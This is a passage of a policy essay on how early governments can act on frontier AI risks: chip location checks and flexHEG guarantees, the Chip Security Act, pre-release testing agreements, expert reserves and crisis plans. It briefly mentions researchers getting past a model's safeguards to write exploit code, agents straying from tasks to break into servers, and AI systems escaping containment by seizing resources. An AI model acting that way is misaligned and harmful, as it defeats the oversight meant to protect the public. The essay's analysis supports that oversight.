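Winter and Bullock avoid the difficulty by not proposing wider emergency powers. That is safer than creating a power as loosely worded as the one in the Kill Switch Act. But officials would still have the Defense Production Act and the supply-chain statutes, which are broad, were written for other purposes, and have already been used as weapons in a contract dispute. A frightened government would use them in an emergency too. A narrow power that expires quickly and displaces the older laws could leave officials with less room for abuse than they have now, though neither bill yet creates such a power.

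## Engineering evidence: governance features built into AI chips

Hardware is the clearest case of long lead time among the options for governing AI. Congress could in principle pass an emergency law within days, but nobody can add a circuit to a chip that is already running in a data centre. Engineers have to design the feature, a factory has to produce it, and data centres have to install enough of the new chips before any rule can rely on it.

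The main proposals would let a government check where a chip is, check what it is running, or enforce limits on what it may run. Software can already check the location of some chips now in use. Enforcing limits reliably would take new hardware that so far exists only as a design.

### Where a chip is

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can outrun light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

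distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2.

If a server sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Measurements from more servers narrow down the chip's location, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* describes schemes with a dozen or more servers.

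A slow network makes a chip look further away than it is, so an honest customer with a poor connection could fail a delay check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests using delay checks to spot anomalies and then following up by video or in person. The paper *export controls*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the costs and benefits of delay checks and physical inspections. It reports that delay checks were more cost-effective and that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections.

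Researchers have demonstrated the method on the H100, one of Nvidia's older graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Nvidia then built its own version, which it was showing privately in December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia (2026) launched it in May as part of a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, the company announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the service. Going from a private demonstration to a limited requirement took about a year, even though nobody had to manufacture anything new.

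It could happen that fast because Nvidia already puts a digital certificate into each data-centre GPU at the factory (CafeF, *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, 2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) traces security features of this kind to customers who wanted better protection for their models and data. Their spending therefore helped fund a governance option, though that was not their purpose.

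CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In October, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that approved countries had "tens of millions of GPUs" in service (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). If both figures refer to the same kind of chip, the service covers half of one per cent of them at most.

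Engineers are also working on the identity check itself. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognise individual GPUs by small differences in their hardware instead of a stored key. They matched up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, though only in small tests.

Location checks would help a government learn sooner that somebody had moved a chip, but they would not show who is using it. A company in China can rent GPUs in Malaysia without importing any, and those GPUs would all pass a location check.

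### What a chip is running

To check that, an authority needs attestation, a signed report on a device's hardware and software that an outsider can verify. Fleet Intelligence already includes a basic form of it. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* describes how the service checks that a GPU is running approved firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that this works on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

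This shows that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not what model the GPU is training. Petrie and colleagues want chips to keep signed records of their work, which software would combine across a data centre. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Such a proof would help a regulator enforce the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, because the regulator otherwise depends heavily on the developer's own count.

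Much of this is still being researched. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the secure mode on existing GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, which include all large training runs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this. Petrie and colleagues listed counting operations as an early research target, along with ways to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

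A chip's attestation records may look the same whether a user has a model search software for flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Better engineering won't remove this limit, because the model does much the same computation in both cases.

### Limits that the chip enforces

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could monitor all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. In its mildest form, flexHEG would only verify claims the chip's owner wanted to prove. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a set size, or by requiring a current licence for certain kinds of work.

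The rules would be software, so whoever held the signing keys could change them as the dangers changed. The keyholder might be the chip's owner, a government, or a group of states that all had to agree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installed an update about every three months, which would keep old rules from staying in force. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Their design keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

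*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to implement these guarantees, including building the necessary parts into new chips, retrofitting existing chips, and changing only firmware or software. As a stopgap, a server's network card could act as the guarantee processor for the whole server. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say that achieving a very high standard of security could take several years.

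The attraction is that states which distrust each other could verify a bargain. In Tan's model of a race between two states, neither would wait because each expected the other to move. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could hold if three conditions were met:

- early detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race at or below 75 per cent;
- the parties see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race;
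- none of them values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as keeping the agreement. The two options are roughly equal at these values, so a state that valued victory more would have reason to cheat even if everyone's chips worked perfectly.

### How fast a new feature spreads

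Suppose the world has one unit of AI computing power when the first chips with a new feature go on sale, and the total then grows by a factor g each year. After t years there are g^t units, and only the original one lacks the feature. Ignoring retirements, the share covered is

1 − g^(−t).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in *AI chips* in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Its earlier estimate, relayed in *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI also mentions weak evidence of a slowdown, so the table includes a much lower rate.

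| Years after the first chips ship | g = 1.5 | g = 2.6 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 62% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 85% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 97% |

Fast growth raises coverage quickly, because new chips soon outnumber old ones, but only once chips with the feature ship. If design and manufacture take d years, the share covered T years after the decision is zero until T reaches d, and 1 − g^(−(T − d)) after that. If "several" years means three, a government that commissioned the feature in January 2027 would have no coverage until January 2030. At current growth, coverage would reach 62 per cent a year later and 90 per cent in the middle of 2032. With g at 1.5, it would not reach 90 per cent until late 2035.

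Although the share of computing capacity without the feature shrinks, the amount does not. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's capacity in January 2026 at just over 15 million H100 equivalents. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 690 million by January 2030, all without the feature. Even when coverage reached 90 per cent, the uncovered tenth would be about 46 times the world's total capacity at the start of 2026. Each further year of delay would multiply the uncovered amount by 2.6.

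That stock would shrink as chips are retired, though perhaps slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price. How much the old chips matter depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could probably govern only the most computing-intensive part of AI development.

The formula also assumes that every new chip has the feature. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 per cent of AI computing power. If it alone adopted the feature and its share stayed at 60 per cent, coverage would be 37 per cent after one year and 51 per cent after two, and could never pass 60 per cent. A rule that applied only to American exports would cover still less, because 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

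### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to becoming law is an export rule of this sort. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators expected to add it to the annual defence bill with two related measures, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the best chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines.

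A scandal then broke over Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia that American authorities are investigating for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker needed to approve the three measures agreed on 3 December to include them in the final defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Kill Switch Act remained in committee. A finished draft seems to be worth much more when lawmakers can attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass.

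The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Senate version gave exporters 180 days to comply and planned stronger protections for a later phase, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. That deadline is realistic only for a method that uses hardware already in the chips. The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If Commerce let companies rely on sworn statements, the government would gain little it could use in a crisis.

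Chip makers opposed the bill for most of this time. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

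Nvidia's own announcement on 30 November makes it hard to argue that chip governance features are unworkable, at least in the case of location checks on recent chips. But Nvidia gave no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia made the promise three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing. It could drop the promise once attention fades, whereas a statute would be harder to abandon.

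Nvidia also disputes that smuggling is a serious problem. It says recent court cases involved less than 0.5 per cent of its controlled products. But court cases cover only detected smuggling. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

### What the features could cost

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even a hundred times that amount would be small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of AI chips in a single alleged diversion scheme, over which prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. The serious objections to location checks do not concern the expense of running them.

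Any system that reports on chips can have its own security flaws. In October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed a serious flaw in another of Nvidia's monitoring tools, which Nvidia has since fixed. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) describes how badly configured copies of the tool also let strangers see what hardware nearly 300 organisations were running. Specialists quoted by TRT World say that engineers can build location checks without weakening a chip's security, and Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design so that anyone could inspect it. That is a fair answer for location checks, where a flaw mostly exposes information, but a flaw in a processor that can halt its chip could shut down many data centres at once. A dispute among states that all had to sign the next update could do the same.

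Industry groups fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about whether location features are back doors, and Kellerman asks whether other countries could tolerate tracking combined with remote shutdown. Supporters expect location checks to increase sales. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that without the checks officials must either restrict exports broadly or accept smuggling, and that with the checks they could approve more sales. Both effects are plausible, because the checks would help buyers whom officials would otherwise refuse but only burden those who can already buy freely. Nobody has shown which group would spend more, and this matters far more to the bill's value than the cost of the software.

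The amount of surveillance depends on how much data the system collects. A delay check needs only a chip's identity and response time, but Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily each GPU is used and how much power it draws, which a customer might not want its supplier to know. Supporters reply that companies, not the government, would do the checking. Nvidia has published the code for the program customers install, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. A less intrusive method, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, has systems confirm only that their neighbours are still beside them, so the seller learns that the systems are together but not exactly where they are.

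The hardest objection to answer is that a government may install a feature for one purpose and use it for another. Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its chips, and CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, so a later law could still require one.

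Foster already plans to propose such a law next year. It would require operators of advanced chips to hold licences, and each chip to verify its licence before it connects. Location checks would make his scheme easier to build, since both need a chip with a secure identity that contacts a server regularly. Supporters can fairly answer that Congress would have to vote again and that, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU. Even so, critics can fairly object that location checks would make the licensing system cheaper to build.

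FlexHEGs raise the same worry more sharply, because their makers would design them to take on new purposes. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose requiring several rival states to approve every rule, and mention permanent permission for some kinds of work. They also argue that governments frightened enough to want such a system would impose some form of oversight anyway, probably with less privacy. Chips configured only to verify claims would give states no new power to coerce anyone, but would leave enforcement to the courts and ministries that already handle it.

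A government can start research before settling these questions, because research and installation are separate decisions. It could pay engineers to build and attack prototypes now, which would get some of the years of design work done without installing a guarantee processor in any data centre. It could also require that the first chips only verify. A crisis would be the worst time to choose who holds the keys, because officials would want the strongest version and have little patience for safeguards.

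## Agreements and staff: access to models and experts on call

Chip features might one day let a developer prove how large a training run was, but finding out whether the finished model can break into a hospital's computers requires testing the model itself. Before release, only the developer has the model, so an outside tester needs either the developer's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary. The American and British governments have mostly relied on permission.

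### What has to be settled before a test

Before testing can start, the two sides have to agree on several things:

- Legal terms: what the testers may do to the model, who owns their findings, and who pays if something goes wrong.
- Security clearance: tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking need cleared people and a secure place to work.
- Computing access: whose servers the testers use, and whether they get a version of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and users may find a way around the refusal.
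- Secrets: the developer worries that its model will leak, and the government worries that the developer will train its next model on the test questions.
- Results: whether other ministries, allied governments or the public may see them.

Early agreement saves time. Suppose lawyers need 30 days to write a contract, and engineers then need 20 days to set up secure access. Clearances take 90 days but can go ahead alongside this work. The tests take 15 days.

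| Settled in advance | Days until results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 |
| Contract only | 105 |
| Clearances only | 65 |
| Contract and clearances | 35 |
| Everything | 15 |

Signing the contract early saves no time in this example, because the testers are still waiting for clearance. A government that announces an access agreement may therefore have shortened its lead time a lot or not at all, depending on what else it has done.

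### The American agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a small testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements and that every major American lab was now taking part. Meta, however, was not among the five companies with agreements.

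The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. When NIST announced the agreements, it did not say what happens if a developer declines to hand over a particular model. Participation is voluntary, so presumably there are no consequences.

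A dispute provides the best public evidence of how fast this can work. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before sharing two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including those on its own staff. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to produce code that exploits software flaws. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

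Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, CAISI had tested the filter and vouched for it, and Commerce had lifted the controls. The centre's existing testers and working relationship with the company must have helped. But the government had still used an export law despite the agreement, even though Anthropic's own tests suggested that weaker models could do the same thing.

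Commerce also got firmer promises from Anthropic, which agreed to give the government access to its frontier models before release, quickly share information about new ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, so these promises carry a penalty that an ordinary voluntary agreement lacks. But as Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls, which leaves Anthropic exposed to an official who simply changes his mind.

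The government can let an agreement lapse too. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said in November that the center had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October news report that three of the center's senior officials were moving to the White House, where an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Having testers close to decision-makers could speed up decisions. Critics fear it will also let politics shape the findings, and outsiders cannot check for this while the findings are unpublished.

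### Britain's access depends on Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access to that model.

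The explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration had reversed itself by 11 October, if the Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is right.

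Britain had what Business Standard calls the world's best-funded government AI body, and developers had cooperated with it for years, but it still lost access for a time because American officials objected. Their objection had some basis, since they wanted to secure their own systems before anyone abroad saw a model that could attack those systems. But a delay of a few weeks can take up all the time between a model's completion and its release. An allied government that wants dependable access needs an agreement with Washington as well as with the companies, preferably one that limits how long the American review can delay its own review. Australia's new institute is in an even weaker position because it has no comparable record of testing.

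### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns tasks to officials but requires nothing of developers. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for early access. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

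The 30 days end at the release to selected partners, which may come well before the public release, so officials could have longer than 30 days to act on a finding. But the period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered two would still be within the framework. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. In the invented example above, 90 days would have been enough for a government that had settled only its clearances, but with 30 days it needs to have settled everything.

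The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. CAISI's agreements are broader, so the order adds to them without replacing them.

The order does deal with several of the matters that hold up testing, by making access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders and intellectual property. But it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract. It also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, wonders whether the government will turn the review into a soft mandate anyway. Later events suggest that this concern was reasonable. After the order against Anthropic in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only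 to approved customers at the government's request.

It is unclear how much of the order officials have carried out. Spencer Fane wrote in August that the government had missed its 1 August deadline, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* report that White House officials said they had met it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios reporting relayed by tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor found that companies had not seen the details of the final version on the day officials were due to brief them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

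Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the procedure. A smaller developer that missed the briefing cannot prepare to use a framework it has never seen, and any days it spends learning the rules during a crisis use up lead time the order was meant to save. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

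### Auditors and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is quoted in ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

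Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That would catch an agent that strayed from its task and broke into someone's server, but not a model that was dangerous even when it worked as intended, such as one that found software flaws for any customer who asked.

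Who hears about a bad audit matters more to a government. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have to report the worst findings to the Secretary of Commerce, but under the Accord the companies police themselves. By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Until it does, the Accord may make the companies more careful, but officials will learn of a danger sooner only if a company chooses to tell them.

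Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company while it develops a model, could do more than evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who already have a desk, an account on the company's systems and a signed contract can start a test almost immediately. They could also notice problems in models that the company uses only in-house, which a review tied to release would miss.

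But the companies made these pledges in public statements, which give evaluators no right to stay if a company asks them to leave. The contract also matters, because an evaluator who may speak only to the host company's managers adds to the company's knowledge but not the government's. An evaluator who may call a named official without asking first is much more useful, but a company will also be much slower to agree to this.

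### Experts on call

Access to models is useful only if the government has people who know what to do with it. Executive Order 14409 directs the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which helps with permanent staff. A reserve corps would instead draw on private-sector experts who keep their ordinary jobs. They would go through clearance and sign contracts in advance, practise occasionally with the government's testers, and come when called.

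Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is an example of experts on call. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it when ministers need scientific advice in an emergency, and chooses participants, mostly academics and government scientists, to suit the problem. It can start quickly, and first met about Covid on 22 January 2020, two months before the first national lockdown. SAGE only advises ministers, who may still take a long time to decide.

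SAGE is only a partial model for AI. Its members can do much of their work from published data, whereas AI testers need hands-on access to a company's most valuable secret. SAGE can also draw on university epidemiologists with no stake in the outcome. But *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American national security think tank CNAS, finds that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies. Employees of these companies should not judge their own employer's models, or a rival's, since their employer profits when a rival's release is delayed. If five companies compete, a rule against conflicts of interest therefore excludes the staff of all five from testing any of the five companies' models.

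Former employees are the natural alternative, but they bring their own difficulties. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run CAISI in April 2026. He was out of the job within four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Giving up shares removes a financial conflict, but it doesn't make someone acceptable to officials who distrust their former employer. A reserve would need its members approved before a crisis, through a process that survives a change of minister.

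Publishing members' names and interests helps with the rest. The British government kept SAGE's membership secret early in the pandemic, then published most of the names in May 2020 after criticism. An AI reserve might have to withhold some names for security, but it could at least publish its rules on shareholdings and on who may test what.

If an AI agent is attacking companies' networks, the reservists' employers will also want their best security people that week. A reserve drawn from the industry under attack may therefore have far fewer people available than its roster lists.

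The Federation of American Scientists would put institutions on call instead of individuals. It wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and they are allowed to take little outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. This solves most of the problems with security clearances and conflicts of interest. But their staff may know less than a developer's engineers about how the newest models behave. It is probably best to have the centres run the tests and to use industry reservists as advisers, who explain how a model works but do not make the final judgement.

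### Is a voluntary agreement an option at all?

Adner and Levinthal's test for a real option requires a credible right to act later. A developer that can decline has not given the government that right, so on a strict reading the access agreements are not options on the model. They do shorten the government's lead time if the developer is willing.

The value of an agreement depends on how likely the developer is to refuse to cooperate. In the decision tree for five years of readiness, preparing was worth $625 million. That gain would disappear if the whole programme also needed a developer's cooperation and the developer refused in three out of ten real emergencies. An agreement by itself costs far less than that programme, so it can be worth signing even with a developer that will probably refuse.

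The chance that a developer will refuse a test is easy to underestimate. CAISI's 40 evaluations show that developers cooperate when a test is routine and the result is unlikely to hurt them much, but they are very little evidence of what a company would do if it expected a test to delay its most important product while a rival was about to release one. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to fall short for roughly this reason, because companies will have more to lose from transparency over time.

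Refusing access also has drawbacks for a company. If it has shared every model for two years and suddenly withholds one, officials learn something from the refusal and may start looking for other ways to get access. The refusal has this effect only when it is visible and the reason for it is clear. De Zoete's letter made the loss of Mythos 5.1 visible, but the cause turned out to be American policy, so the loss was not evidence that the model was unusually dangerous.

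The government can also deter companies from refusing by threatening to use some other power, as Commerce did with Anthropic. Spencer Fane argues that the criminal penalties behind the export order made the voluntary system coercive in practice. Such threats do produce access, but a company that fears a shutdown with 90 minutes' notice has a reason to be careful about what it lets officials find. Other companies will have noticed how Anthropic was treated and have the same reason to be careful.

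A narrow legal duty to provide access in stated circumstances would be more predictable. CNAS recommends that officials plan now for mandatory testing in case voluntary testing fails. The agreements would still be useful alongside such a duty. In the invented example, a government that could compel access but had settled nothing else would wait 105 days for results. A government with a complete agreement but no power to compel access would wait 15 days, but would never get results if the developer refused. A government with both would wait 15 days even if the developer objected, provided that the developer obeyed the law.

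## Crisis plans and exercises

Even when a test result arrives in 15 days, somebody still has to decide whether it amounts to an emergency and what to do about it. With a crisis plan, a government makes as much of that decision as possible in advance, so the plan mainly shortens D, the time the government takes to decide.

### What a plan has to settle

An AI crisis plan has to answer four questions:

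- Who declares an emergency, and on what evidence?
- Who leads the response, when the harm may fall between the ministries for technology, health and defence?
- Which measures are available, such as restricting access to a model or isolating the systems it has reached, and who may order each one?
- Who speaks to the developer and to other governments?

If no plan mentions AI, officials will probably use whichever existing plan seems closest. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, explains why that could go badly in Australia. The closest category there is a cyber incident, where the cybersecurity minister leads the response. But that category covers only events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects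 none of these, so the wrong minister might lead with the wrong advisers, or no minister might take charge.

Researchers have proposed different ways to fill the gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt conditional commitments, which tie safety measures to the capabilities a model reaches. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), Chatham House's report on preparing for an AI crisis, focuses mostly on cooperation between states.

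| | What the proposal settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them and prepare containment measures | The threshold for an emergency, and which official declares it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers fix capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires | Which authority takes charge if a developer cannot contain the emergency |
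| Wilkinson and colleagues | AI safety institutes get crisis mandates, and diplomats draft agreements and set up back-channels | The triggers, which each government would set, and how states would enforce an agreement |

The most important part of a crisis plan is the threshold that triggers it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues asked the American government to define triggers, hold drills and give each agency a clear role. A year later, Somani and colleagues still found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

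A threshold based on damage is easy to defend in public but may be reached too late. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades incidents by severity. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the system remain. A government that waited for Level 5 would have a clear mandate to act but few useful options. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

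Capability thresholds come much earlier, since a developer can test for a dangerous skill before anyone uses it. They also depend on the developer keeping its word. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, and that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so. This is a good reason to put such commitments into law, as they propose. But their subject is preventing a crisis, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and a country also needs plans for responding to one. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little work addresses what to do once a system is outside human control.

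Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases, as a precedent for drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. American officials had a full draft ready years before other countries agreed to it. For an AI agreement, Wilkinson and colleagues would settle the scope and main obligations first, keep the rest modular so that it can be adapted to events, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. They also admit that a crisis may not bring states together. They conclude from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid that cooperation is most likely when nobody disputes the cause and the harm falls on all major powers alike. An attack by an AI system could easily meet neither condition.

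### Is China the only country with a plan?

The Strategist claimed in February 2026 that China alone had a national plan for an AI crisis. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for incidents involving generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery.

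The guidelines mostly tell companies how to handle their own incidents, which is less than the word "plan" suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that China's mechanisms for emergency preparedness "remain underdeveloped", and that its AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. But China has a well-established general emergency system with defined responsibilities, which could make up for some of the missing detail.

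The article doesn't survey other countries' plans, so it gives no evidence for the word "only". Australia's National AI Plan also assigns AI incidents to a national crisis framework, though that framework does not list AI as a hazard. The claim is fair if it means that China's top-level emergency plan names AI. Neither account shows that China has decided who would order a frontier model shut down or who would call Washington.

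### What AI exercises have found

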